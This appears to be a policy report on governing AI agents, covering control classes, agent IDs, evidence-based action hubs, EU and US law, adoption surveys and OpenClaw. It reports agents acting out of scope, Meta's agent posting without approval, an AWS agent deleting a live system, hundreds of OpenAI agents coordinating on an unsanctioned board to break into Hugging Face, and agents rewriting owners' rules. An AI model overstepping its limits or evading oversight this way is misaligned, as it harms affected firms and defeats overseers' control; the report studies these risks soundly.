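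Chan and colleagues propose agent channels, which give agents a separate way to access a service. A shop might offer agents their own interface, or internet providers might reserve a block of addresses for them. If a malicious instruction spread from agent to agent, the shop could close its agent channel and keep serving people. To attract agents, the shop could make the channel faster and allow more requests per minute. This should work best on agents whose operators want reliable service. The operator of the fraudulent refund agent would rather use the website meant for people. Chan and colleagues also noted in 2025 that the incentive might not last, because agents struggled with websites built for people at the time but could soon get better at using them.

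A different approach is to stop asking whose agent is at the door. In *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026), Salfeld-Nebgen points out that hospitals don't supervise a doctor's reasoning but do require proof of certain facts before anyone dispenses a controlled drug. He applies the same idea to agents in four steps:

1. The agent declares what it wants to do, and a central program, the hub, gives this request a unique number and a list of the evidence it needs.
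2. The agent collects the evidence from independent sources. Each source checks one fact and signs its answer, together with the request number and an expiry time, with a secret key that the agent doesn't have.
3. The hub verifies the signatures and applies a fixed rule, with refusal as the default.
4. If the rule permits the action, the hub carries it out or issues a narrow permission, and records the decision in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed.

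In his software example, an agent needs signed answers from a testing service, a code-review service and a security scanner before it can release new code. The hub allows the release only if the tests have passed and cover at least 80% of the code, two reviewers have approved it, no review comments remain open, and the scan shows no critical or high-severity flaws.

For refunds, a shop could require a signed confirmation from the delivery company that the kettle had come back. A false claim would then fail whether it came from a bank's agent or a forgotten one, so the agent's class would no longer matter. Salfeld-Nebgen's proposal is therefore the main challenge to the second step of the argument, because if enough dangerous actions required such evidence, planners could worry less about the mix of organization-controlled and independent agents.

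The approach is still a proof of concept with two worked examples, and how far it can go is uncertain. It covers only actions already designated as high-risk. Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that a source can sign something untrue, that facts can change before the evidence expires, and that an agent can break a harmful plan into steps that are each legitimate. Collecting signatures also takes time and money, which makes the approach a poor fit for routine work. It works only if the agent has no other way to act. A company can keep its passwords from its agents, but a hobbyist's agent that has his bank login can bypass any hub unless the bank itself requires the evidence. The approach therefore seems most promising where a few institutions guard an action, as banks and pharmacies do, and would do little about harassment or spam.

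### Agent identifiers

Many of these measures would work better if agents could prove who stands behind them. Chan and colleagues distinguish three tools that people often lump together as "agent ID":

- Identity binding links an agent or its actions to a legal person, in the way that a license plate links a car to a driver. Someone first verifies the person's identity and then attaches it to the agent.
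- Certification provides claims about an agent that others can check, such as which tools it can use or how much autonomy its operator has allowed it.
- An agent ID, in the strict sense, is a unique identifier for one running instance of an agent. It can carry the certificates and the link to a legal person.

If an agent splits a task among several helpers, its identifier can link the helpers back to that agent. A platform could then trace a hundred small refund claims to one source.

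None of this requires the owner's name to be public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and release it only under set conditions, much as internet providers can identify a customer to investigators. But Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity can still expose whistleblowers and that leaked records would help attackers choose their targets, so they don't recommend identity binding for every use.

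Getting agents to carry identifiers is the harder problem. Companies have a commercial reason to identify their agents, because customers and suppliers prefer a partner they can sue. Yet of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues studied, only ChatGPT Agent signed its web requests cryptographically so that websites could verify their origin. People who run agents to deceive others have good reason not to identify them, so voluntary identifiers would probably spread first among the agents that need them least. An unattended agent's identifier could also mislead, because it might still point to an employee who left years ago.

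Certificates can attract untrustworthy applicants. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. Independent agents are likely to carry identifiers only if important services refuse agents without them, which is hard for a service that must also admit people and ordinary software.

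### What companies will build without being told to

In *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, Chan argues that companies will provide most agent infrastructure because it makes their products more valuable. He expects them to build tools that help users control their own agents, such as spending limits, revocable permissions, action previews and undo functions. He also expects them to build systems that let agents interact with websites and each other, including ways for platforms to admit useful agents and block malicious ones.

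If he is right, the gap between companies and private owners will narrow somewhat. A hobbyist whose agent has a spending limit and an undo function has some of the same controls as an employer. But the hobbyist has to leave these tools on, and Chan notes that a vendor could set the default limit too high or hide the undo function. An unattended agent has no user to operate them.

The incentive is weaker for tools that protect everyone at once, such as a system that pools anonymized data from many companies to detect a large-scale failure, or a "circuit breaker" that restricts agents during an emergency, as stock exchanges halt trading when prices collapse. Few customers choose an agent because it adds less to such risks. US regulators standardized circuit breakers for stock markets only after the crash of 1987, which suggests that the equivalent for agents may also come late. Even so, Chan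 thinks the only gap that clearly requires government action is access to official systems for verifying identity documents. He recommends monitoring the others for now. That seems reasonable for security or compatibility, where customers will complain, but riskier for agents that nobody supervises, because the people they harm may not be customers of any company.

### Legal duties that require an identifiable company

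Someone has to carry out a legal duty, and lawmakers have mostly chosen companies. The EU AI Act assigns duties chiefly to providers and deployers. According to the European Commission's *Article 3*, which reproduces the Act's definitions, a provider develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system "under its authority", except in a "personal non-professional activity".

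Under this exception, the owners of most personal agents don't have the duties of a deployer, which include monitoring the operation of high-risk systems, according to the law firm Freshfields. Someone whose agent books their holidays has no such duty, though they might acquire it by using the agent for paid work in a high-risk field. The definition of a provider includes private individuals and free releases, so a hobbyist who publishes an agent could in principle count as one. An unsanctioned workplace agent is in professional use, but it is unclear whether a firm is using an agent under its authority if it doesn't know the agent exists. An unattended agent may have no user to whom a deployer's duties could apply.

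The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that agents are not a separate legal category and that the Act's rules for AI systems and general-purpose models apply to them. Transparency rules for agents that interact with people or generate content took effect on August 2, 2026. The requirements for high-risk systems start on December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the system. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment that postponed these requirements from their original dates took effect on July 27.

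The Act's duties on model developers can affect more kinds of agents than its duties on deployers. Companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models must manage those models' risks, including risks from their use in agents. If a developer responds by training its model differently, the change also affects personal and unattended agents that use the model.

The main federal arrangement in the United States is the White House accord, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. An auditor at OpenAI could improve the monitoring of a hobbyist's agent that runs on a model rented from OpenAI, but the commitments don't affect an agent that runs on a downloaded Chinese model.

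Congress is considering binding rules but has passed none. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act released an outline on November 19. The act would require safety frameworks, incident reports and greater transparency from frontier labs, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). By December 4 there was a discussion draft. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

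The liability clause is unusual because it can work without identifying the operator. A shop that lost money to an unattended agent could sue the developer even if nobody could find the agent's owner. How much this would add to coverage depends on how courts would treat a model that someone had downloaded and retrained before it did harm. The developer would also have to be within reach of an American court.

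Other attempts to extend liability are at an earlier stage or have stalled. Under the CLAIM Act, a proposal from Representative Lori Trahan, third parties would face fewer obstacles to taking an AI developer to court, as Wu (2026) reported in October in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. The EU withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and a member of the European Parliament discuss the gaps this left, including the difficulty of dividing responsibility among the companies behind one system. Centrist parties in the Parliament disagree about bringing such rules back, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

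### How the mix changes coverage

An invented example shows how the mix affects coverage. Of 100 agents, organizations control 80, employees run 12 without approval, private people run 7, and 1 has nobody in charge. Suppose each organization-controlled agent causes 1 unit of expected harm a year. Each unsanctioned or personal agent causes 3 because fewer people check it, and the agent with nobody in charge causes 20 because nobody stops it when it goes wrong.

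The total expected harm is 80 + 36 + 21 + 20 = 157 units. If employers' controls reach 90% of the agents in the first class and none of the others, they cover 72 of the 100 agents but only 46% of the expected harm (72 of the 157 units).

Now suppose the mix shifts to 60, 20, 15 and 5. Employers still reach 90% of the agents in their class, or 54 of 60. But total expected harm has risen to 60 + 60 + 45 + 100 = 265 units, so their controls cover 54% of all agents and 20% of expected harm.

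If class *i* has a share *s*ᵢ of the agents and an expected harm *h*ᵢ per agent, a measure that reaches a fraction *c*ᵢ of the agents in each class covers Σ*s*ᵢ*c*ᵢ of all agents and Σ*s*ᵢ*c*ᵢ*h*ᵢ / Σ*s*ᵢ*h*ᵢ of the expected harm. If *c* is the same for every class, both fractions equal *c* regardless of the mix. For example, developer monitoring that reached 80% of each class would cover 80% of the harm.

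The percentages for employers' controls depend heavily on the harm weights, which nobody has measured. Other weights give these results:

| Harm per agent (organization-controlled, unsanctioned, personal, nobody in charge) | Harm covered, first mix | Harm covered, second mix |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 72% | 54% |
| 1, 3, 3, 3 | 51% | 30% |
| 1, 3, 3, 20 | 46% | 20% |
| 1, 3, 3, 100 | 30% | 8% |
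| 10, 3, 3, 20 | 82% | 67% |

The last row is plausible. Companies' agents may have access to payrolls, medical records and production systems, while many personal agents can reach little more than one person's mailbox. If access matters more than supervision, employers' controls cover a larger share of harm than of agents. Coverage is lower in the second mix whatever positive weights one chooses, because the organizational class is smaller and every other class is larger.

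The example also helps with deciding where to spend effort. Under the original weights and the first mix, extending employers' controls to half of the unsanctioned agents would cover another 11% of the harm, while finding someone to take charge of the one agent that has nobody in charge would cover another 13%.

### If the rarest agents do the most harm

One could object that these shares mislead, because a very small class of agents may cause nearly all the damage. If the agent with nobody in charge has a weight of 1,000, for instance because it might spread through critical systems before anyone reacts, employers' controls cover 6% of the harm in the first mix and 1% in the second. Whether organizations control 80% or 60% of agents then hardly seems to matter.

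The objection is right about the organizational share but not about the mix. With that weight, total harm grows about four and a half times between the two mixes, almost entirely because the number of agents with nobody in charge goes from 1 to 5. Planners would then need a more precise estimate of the number of agents in the smallest class than of anything else. A forecast of only the organizational share would hide that number, since a fall from 99% to 98% looks trivial but can mean twice as many independent agents. Planners who accept the high weight should also put more effort into hosts and payment services, which can act on an agent without an operator's help.

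### If companies control their agents badly

A second objection is that separating organizations from everyone else is the wrong distinction. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July belonged to OpenAI, and the business platforms in the AI Agent Index disclosed less about safety than the chat products did. A hobbyist who watches one agent closely may well cause less trouble than a firm that runs thousands and doesn't know how many it has.

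Classifying agents by who controls them shows who could act if an agent behaved badly, not how well it behaves. A regulator can order a firm to keep logs, can inspect them, and can fine the firm if they are missing. A careful hobbyist may keep better logs, but no regulator is likely to ask for them, and nobody would notice if the hobbyist stopped keeping them.

The objection does expose a weak assumption in the example, that employers' controls reach 90% of the agents in their class. If the controls reached only half, they would cover 25% of the harm in the first mix instead of 46%. Coverage would fall nearly as much as it does in the shift to the second mix, even though no agent would have changed class.

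## Agents inside organizations: how many, and how well controlled

No statistical office counts the agents that companies run. Official surveys count firms that use AI of any kind, which gives an upper limit on the number with approved agents, and a few surveys cover agents separately. Most of the evidence on whether firms can see and stop the agents they have approved comes from companies that sell security or advice.

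### Firms that use AI

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to about 200,000 businesses, from a sample of 1.2 million. For most of the past year the Bureau asked whether each business had used AI "in any of its business functions" in the last two weeks. According to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, the share answering yes rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in the two weeks to October 4, 2026.

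Older figures aren't comparable with these. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) explains that the original question covered only AI used "in producing goods or services", which left out simple tasks like drafting emails. The wording changed again on October 19, 2026. Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026) found that the Bureau now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI" because of an executive order. A note in the question explains that SI used to be called AI, but the examples are also new and include virtual agents for customer service, so the next results could change even if firms' use of AI doesn't.

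Large firms are much more likely to use AI than small ones. In Willison's averages of the six surveys up to early October, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21% to 24% in every size group below 50 employees.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) draws on the best survey available, using a special set of AI questions that the Bureau added between November 2025 and February 2026. About 117,000 businesses answered, a response rate of around 10%. If firms that use AI were more likely to respond, the true share of firms using it is lower than the survey's estimate.

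### Why other surveys find so much more

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares three figures for AI adoption in the United States at the end of 2025, which range from 18% to 78%. The Census Bureau found that 18% of firms used AI. In a survey of individuals, 41% of the workforce reported using generative AI at work. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta surveyed executives and estimated that 78% of the labor force worked at firms that had adopted AI, or 54% if only large language models counted.

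Allen thinks differences in samples and units explain most of the spread. Firms with at least 250 employees are 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of the workers, so any figure that weights firms by headcount mostly describes big companies.

The Census data can be used to check this. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* puts adoption at 18% of firms, or 32% when the same answers are weighted by employment. Weighting closes 14 of the 60 points between the Census figure and the executives' figure. The remaining 46 must have other causes, such as who answered and what they counted as use. About a tenth of Census respondents said they didn't know whether their firm used AI. Executives may know more, but they may also feel pressure to report adoption, and they can set a low threshold for what counts as use. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries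 for *Firm Data on AI* and found that 69% of firms used AI, while the executives' own use averaged 1.5 hours a week.

Payment records give a third kind of figure. St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of all businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026. But the data come from Ramp, a company that handles business spending, so they cover only its customers. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, puts the exact figure at 55.9% and points out that such data miss free tools and can't show whether anyone uses a paid one. He also examines a May and June survey by the consultancy McKinsey, in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organization regularly used AI in at least one business function. Of the 1,719 respondents, 36% worked at organizations with revenue above $1 billion.

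### Firms that use agents

Results vary even more among surveys that ask about agents in particular, from about 1% of firms to 84%. The lowest figure comes from DSIT's *AI Adoption Research* (2026), a telephone survey for Britain's technology ministry. Plumb's *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (2026) reports the highest, from a survey by the technology news site VentureBeat of its own readers and panel members.

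Three others fall in between. Statistics Canada's *Business conditions in Canada, second quarter of 2026* (2026) has a category for virtual agents and chatbots. *Canadian firms slow to employ AI agents, survey shows* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports a survey of software executives by the investment firm Georgian and the research firm NewtonX. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a survey of large organizations by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) for the security company Cequence.

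| Source | Who answered | Date | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT | 3,500 UK firms with at least 5 employees | February to May 2025 | Agentic AI | 7% of AI users, about 1% of all firms |
| Statistics Canada | Canadian businesses | Second quarter of 2026 | "Virtual agents or chat bots" | 28% of AI users, about 5% of all businesses |
| Hemmadi | Executives at large and growing Canadian business-software companies | Reported May 2026 | Having adopted agentic AI | 44% |
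| Mascellino | 202 technology and security leaders | Reported September 2026 | Scaling agentic AI across several departments | 46% |
| Plumb | 140 VentureBeat readers and panel members | August 2026 | Deploying any autonomous agents | 84% |

Most of this range comes from who was surveyed. A British building firm with six employees is unlikely to run agents, while a reader of VentureBeat's business AI coverage probably works somewhere that does. Timing also matters, because DSIT's interviews ended in May 2025 and agents have spread quickly since. For example, Anthropic reports that the share of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub with signs of a coding agent has more than doubled since late 2025.

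The two government surveys allow a rough estimate for the United States. If 7% to 28% of American firms that use AI had agents, that would be 2% to 7% of all American firms. The lower ratio is out of date and the higher one includes chatbots that can't act, so the true share of all firms could be below or above this range, but it seems more likely to be near or above the top than near the bottom.

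The number of firms using agents is weak evidence of the number of agents, however. Many of the organizations in EMA's survey run dozens in production. Large firms are a small minority of all firms but probably operate most of the agents that organizations control, so surveys of them are useful even though they misrepresent business as a whole. Gartner and IDC forecast the number of agents, but there is no count to check their forecasts against.

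### Nominal and effective control

A firm has nominal control of an agent if it has approved the agent, assigned someone to oversee it and written rules for it. It has effective control if its staff can see what the agent is doing and stop it before it does much damage. Only an agent under effective control counts as organization-controlled, but a firm asked how many agents it controls would presumably count every agent it has approved.

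In EMA's survey, 94% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 32.7% restricted agents to the minimum access their work required. About 47% had no reliable inventory of their agents, and just over 46% couldn't easily produce a full record of what a particular agent had done in the past 30 days.

About a third of the organizations surveyed said they could automatically detect and contain an agent's out-of-scope action within minutes, and another 54.5% said they needed hours and manual work. Hours may be fine for an agent that drafts reports, but an agent that issues refunds could empty an account in that time.

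The survey's best-known result is that agents had acted outside their intended scope at 65% of the organizations, with a measurable impact at 29%. Mascellino doesn't quote the question, and "outside scope" could mean anything from sending an unwanted email to deleting a database. The 65% is also a share of organizations rather than agents, and a large firm can easily be included because it may run many agents. If a firm runs 50 agents and each has an independent 2% chance of overstepping in a year, the chance that at least one does so is 64%, so the survey result is compatible with agents that rarely overstep.

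The inventory figure matters more for planning. The earlier coverage example assumed that employers' controls reach 90% of the agents in their class, but only 53% of the organizations in EMA's survey had a reliable inventory. The 90% assumption still looks optimistic after allowing for two caveats: the first figure is a share of agents and the second a share of firms, and a firm without an inventory may supervise its most dangerous agents well.

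EMA also found that organizations had ended or indefinitely paused about 30% of their agent pilots. Many had not cleaned up afterward, even though the agents had credentials and access to live systems, which makes these pilots a likely source of unattended agents.

Other surveys from 2026 agree that governance lags behind deployment:

- Deloitte surveyed 3,235 business and technology leaders in 24 countries, all directly involved in their organizations' AI programs, and published the results in January. Only 21% said they had a mature governance model for agents, while 74% expected to use agents at least moderately by 2027.
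- The research firm Vanson Bourne surveyed 3,600 decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in revenue, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*. More than half said their teams' AI systems could act within set rules without routine review, or finish whole processes without approval. The 87% of the title wanted a better way to approve, monitor and control AI. The same proportion wanted approvals to go faster.
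- EY (2026) reached the same conclusion in September from a survey of senior AI executives.

These results are less independent than they look, because Deloitte and EY sell advice on governance and Cequence sells security products, so all three benefit if executives worry. Respondents also had to decide for themselves what "mature" and "better" meant, and few managers would say that their controls need no improvement. EMA's findings on inventories and audit trails are more convincing because a respondent could check the answer. In Vanson Bourne's survey, 90% of companies with revenue below $5 billion wanted better controls, compared with 70% of larger ones, perhaps because the largest firms have bigger compliance departments.

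### Changes to live systems without review

Whether firms let agents change production systems, the ones customers depend on, without a person checking first is one measure of how much they trust them. Plumb reports that the share of agent-using organizations that allow or plan to allow this fell from 75% in July to 56% in August.

The 56% includes the 32% that already allowed such changes, though only for specific low-risk agents or changes that had passed automated tests. The other 24% were building toward allowing them within a year. Because plans are easy to revise, the combined figure could fall without any firm withdrawing a permission.

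Chance alone probably doesn't explain the fall. About 118 of August's 140 respondents worked at organizations that used agents. If the July group was about as large, two random samples from the same population would rarely differ by more than 12 percentage points, but the July and August samples differ by 19. The share that expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future also rose, from 20% to 42%.

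But neither sample was random. Each month a separate group of readers chose to answer, and August's group had a larger share of people with the final say over AI purchases (53%, up from 44%). Plumb notes that the figure also fell among those buyers, from 88% to 61%, so their larger share can't explain the whole drop. The two groups could still have differed in industry, company size or experience with agents.

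The fall is more likely a difference between two groups of readers than a real change in companies' plans. Companies seldom reverse engineering plans within a month, and two surveys are too few to establish a trend. A real change is still possible, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and 61% of the August respondents whose organizations test AI before release said that, within the past year, an agent or other AI feature had passed the tests and then failed in front of customers. A survey that asked the same firms several times would show which explanation is right.

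### Unsanctioned agents at work

Employees have long used software their employers hadn't approved, and they do the same with AI. A manager at a Canadian healthcare company told Vanson Bourne about uploading company information to an AI app despite understanding the risk, and said that "blocking access doesn't work".

It is hard to say how many agents this involves. ONS, the British statistics office, found in mid-2026 that 55% of employees used AI for work or education, while 35% of businesses with at least ten employees used it. The first figure counts people and the second counts firms, so the 20-point gap does not measure unsanctioned use. Large employers are more likely to use AI, so there would be a gap even if every employee had permission. The 55% also includes self-employed people, who don't need an employer's permission.

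The American data come closer. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, while 18% of firms used it in a business function. According to TinyFish, which summarizes the paper, 6.8% of firms reported use by workers but not by the firm, or roughly a third of the firms where workers used AI. TinyFish cautions that this isn't a measure of unauthorized use, because one question covered two weeks and the other six months. A representative of the firm also answered both questions, so somebody there knew about the reported use, and any use that employees kept secret is missing.

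In Vanson Bourne's survey of large companies, 31% reported unapproved AI tools. Neither this figure nor the Cloud Security Alliance's 82% measures the number of agents. Allen doubts that unsanctioned use is still a major reason why surveys of workers and surveys of firms differ.

None of these sources gives the share of workplace agents that are unsanctioned. A range of 10% to 30% seems reasonable, but it is a judgment. The upper end is based on the one-third figure in the Census data. The range extends down to 10% because many unapproved tools are chatbots, and because an agent needs access to company systems to be of much use, which an employee may not be able to grant without the IT department noticing.

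Even this range changes the split considerably. Suppose 80 of every 100 active agents work for an organization and the other 20 are independent.

| Unsanctioned share of workplace agents | Organizations' share if it includes unsanctioned agents | Organizations' share if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 72% |
| 20% | 80% | 64% |
| 30% | 80% | 56% |

In the last row, counting the unsanctioned agents as independent raises the number of independent agents from 20 to 44. The effect is larger when more of the agents work for organizations. If 95 of the 100 agents did, and 30% of those were unsanctioned, the organizations' share would be 95% with the unsanctioned agents included and about 67% without them. Two forecasters could therefore agree about every agent and still publish very different splits, so it is safer to report unsanctioned agents separately.

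### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) records what people did, whereas surveys record what managers believe about supervision. The study uses two datasets from late 2025 and early 2026. The first is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) from thousands of customers of Anthropic's API. It covers many kinds of agent, but the researchers couldn't link the calls into whole tasks. The second is about 500,000 Claude Code sessions, which they could follow from start to finish, though nearly all involved programming. To protect privacy, Claude classified the data, and the researchers didn't read the underlying conversations.

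New users let Claude Code act without any approvals in a fifth of sessions, rising to over 40% among users with 750 sessions of experience. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

Anthropic interprets this as people no longer approving each step and instead watching the work and intervening when something goes wrong. That would still be effective control, and perhaps a better kind, since a person who approves hundreds of requests soon stops reading them. But experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks that need more correction. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some of the change may only reflect people finding the setting that changes this. Users who are away can't interrupt,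 so the interruption rate is weak evidence of whether anyone was watching the uninterrupted turns.

In the API data, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and only 0.8% looked irreversible. The 73% figure is probably too high, because Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones. Employers who rely on case-by-case approval may therefore have the least human oversight on complex tasks, where mistakes are hardest to spot. Anthropic advises against rules that require a person to approve every action, and wants regulators to ask whether someone is in a position to intervene.

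The study doesn't compare company accounts with private ones, so it can't show whether employees supervise agents better than hobbyists do. The one hint is that the longest runs became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suggests that people may have returned from hobby projects over the holidays to more narrowly defined tasks at work, which would mean that people give agents more freedom in their own time. But the number of Claude Code users also doubled between January and mid-February, and that could have shortened the longest runs too.

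### Incidents at companies that owned their agents

In the spring of 2026, an agent that Meta had built for internal use posted advice in a company forum without an employee's approval. A second employee followed the advice, causing a security incident in which staff gained access to sensitive company and customer information. Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race* reports that Meta confirmed the unapproved post and said it had no evidence that any employee had looked at the data. The same article describes a 13-hour outage at Amazon Web Services, after a person misconfigured an agent's permissions and the agent deleted and rebuilt a live system.

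Both companies had nominal control of their agents. Meta's approval step didn't prevent the post, and Amazon's agent had permissions nobody meant to give it. Yet each company could trace what had happened and had the authority to correct it.

The break-in at Hugging Face was much more serious. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, investigated it for METR and spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary of the findings that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, communicated on an unsanctioned message board between July 7 and 13. About 700 of them joined the attack. More than 50 had posted on the board within hours of the first message, so a firm that needs hours to contain one agent could face dozens. OpenAI later said that agents in training had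 used such boards since May.

Having an accountable owner did little to prevent the attack, but it made the investigation much easier. OpenAI had kept records, and it gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning and made staff available for interviews. If hundreds of private individuals had run those agents on downloaded models, investigators would have had to find each owner first, and many owners might have kept no logs. The investigation still depended on OpenAI's cooperation. Under the agreed terms, the investigators didn't assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, so their report can't show which controls would have stopped the agents sooner.

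## Personal agents: what OpenClaw and Moltbook show

When individuals run agents at home, no company can hand over the transcripts, so researchers must rely on public traces. Most of these come from OpenClaw, the best-known program for running a personal agent, and Moltbook, a social site where OpenClaw agents post. Both became famous at the start of 2026. Their records show roughly how many people tried a personal agent and how quickly most lost interest, but they are much less useful for identifying who runs a particular agent.

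### How OpenClaw works

OpenClaw is free, open-source software that runs in the background on its owner's computer. The owner messages the agent through an app such as WhatsApp or Telegram. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) describes OpenClaw's three main parts. The gateway manages the agent's connections and runs its tools. Skills are text files that each explain how to do one kind of task, such as using a particular website. The heartbeat is a timer that by default wakes the agent every 30 minutes to work through a checklist.

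The owner's instructions are text files too. *Agents Unleashed*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes separate files for facts about the user, the agent's identity, its tools and the rules for its behavior. Another, HEARTBEAT.md, covers when and how the agent should connect to other applications. Both the owner and the agent can edit these files, so an agent can rewrite rules its owner gave it. The owner also chooses the model. Claude and Meta's Llama are the defaults, but models from Google and OpenAI also work.

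OpenClaw's *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally* (2026) gives the example of an agent that checks a parent's inbox for school emails at each heartbeat and sends the parent a Telegram message if homework is due. The agent may do this while the parent is asleep, but it isn't self-directed, because the parent chose the task.

The timer also makes it easy for a personal agent to be left running unattended. If the parent loses interest, the heartbeat continues until somebody switches off the computer or the model account runs out of money.

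### What stars, downloads and scans measure

Peter Steinberger, a software developer, built OpenClaw as a weekend project in Austria and launched it in November 2025. By mid-February it had more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Hires OpenClaw Creator Peter Steinberger*. Public interest, measured by Google search data, peaked in March and has fallen a long way since (Franzen, 2026, *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding*).

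Huxiu's *OpenClaw 2.0发布难阻用户流失，龙虾之父困于浪潮* (2026) has the most detailed figures on the decline. OpenClaw gained about 5,900 stars a day in February and March, or about 41,000 a week, but only about 800 a week in the last two weeks of August. A rival program, Hermes Agent, was then gaining nearly 9,000 a week, so some hobbyists had probably switched programs rather than given up. Still, Hermes Agent was growing far more slowly than OpenClaw had in the spring.

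The total number of stars doesn't show such a decline, because people rarely remove a star. ClawBeat's *Why Everyone Stopped Talking About OpenClaw?* (2026) reports over 390,000 stars in October and more than 135,000 installations that anyone on the internet could reach. The installation figure is only a rough guide, because ClawBeat was summarizing another article and gives no date for the scan. The AI Corner quotes Steinberger's own count of the people who have worked on the project.

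| Measure | Figure | What one unit is | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub stars | Over 390,000 | An account that bookmarked the project | Whether its owner ever installed OpenClaw |
| Weekly downloads | 1.5 million at the March peak | One copy fetched, including updates and automated tests | How many machines fetched copies, and whether they still run them |
| Internet-exposed installations | Over 135,000 | A copy that answers requests from the open internet | Copies behind a home router or a firewall |
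| People reporting problems or proposing changes | Over 18,000 | An account that wrote to the project | Ordinary users who never write |

The download figures conflict. Huxiu reports that downloads peaked at just over 1.5 million a week in mid-March and had fallen back to their pre-boom level by the end of August. But in July, OpenClaw's *Introducing the OpenClaw Foundation* (2026) announced "4.5 million new claws being born every week". If a new claw is a download, either the July figure is too high or the peak came later than Huxiu reports. A new claw is very unlikely to mean a new owner, since at that rate OpenClaw would gain almost 60 million owners in three months.

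Even a correct download count would overstate the number of owners. OpenClaw published 106 releases in 230 days, so an owner who installed every update would download it about 3.2 times a week. At that rate, 1.5 million weekly downloads would mean about 470,000 machines, and 4.5 million would mean about 1.4 million machines. The true numbers would be lower if some downloads were automated and higher if some owners skipped updates. Several hundred thousand active OpenClaw agents at the spring peak seems a reasonable guess, but the true number could easily be three times higher or lower.

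Unlike the other measures, scans of exposed installations can find agents whose owners have forgotten them. Monthly scans could show how many old copies keep responding without ever being updated, which would be some of the first direct evidence on unattended agents.

### How companies drew personal agents toward themselves

On February 15, Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported that he had been losing up to $10,000 a month on the project and that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had also courted him. He promised on his blog, steipete, that OpenClaw would move to a foundation and stay independent. The foundation is now a nonprofit with OpenAI as a major donor, and Steinberger leads a team inside OpenAI that works on improvements the two organizations share.

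Other companies built products on OpenClaw. Microsoft's Scout offers businesses always-on agents with their own identities and extra security controls. NVIDIA's NemoClaw installs OpenClaw with open-weight models and a secure environment to run them in. Engineering firms such as Siemens are building on NemoClaw. In February the owner of AI.com promised a version for people without technical skills, though Willison thought it looked like vaporware because visitors could only reserve a name.

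These products affect the split in different ways. An agent that Microsoft's customers run for their own business is organization-controlled, even though the code began as a hobbyist's project. If a private person rents a hosted version, the agent remains personal because that person still sets its tasks, but the host can see it and stop it. By contrast, a hobbyist who uses NemoClaw to run an open-weight model on his own hardware no longer depends on a model developer's service.

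OpenClaw 2.0, released on August 31, added features for teams. Colleagues can join an agent's session without the agent losing what it has learned, the program records who wrote each instruction, and an administrator must approve requests for wider access. Franzen thinks OpenClaw now has most of the security features companies want, though not all of them are on by default. He also points out that a session can continue after any one employee leaves it. This could reduce the number of forgotten agents, but only if someone remembers to ask a colleague to take over when an employee leaves.

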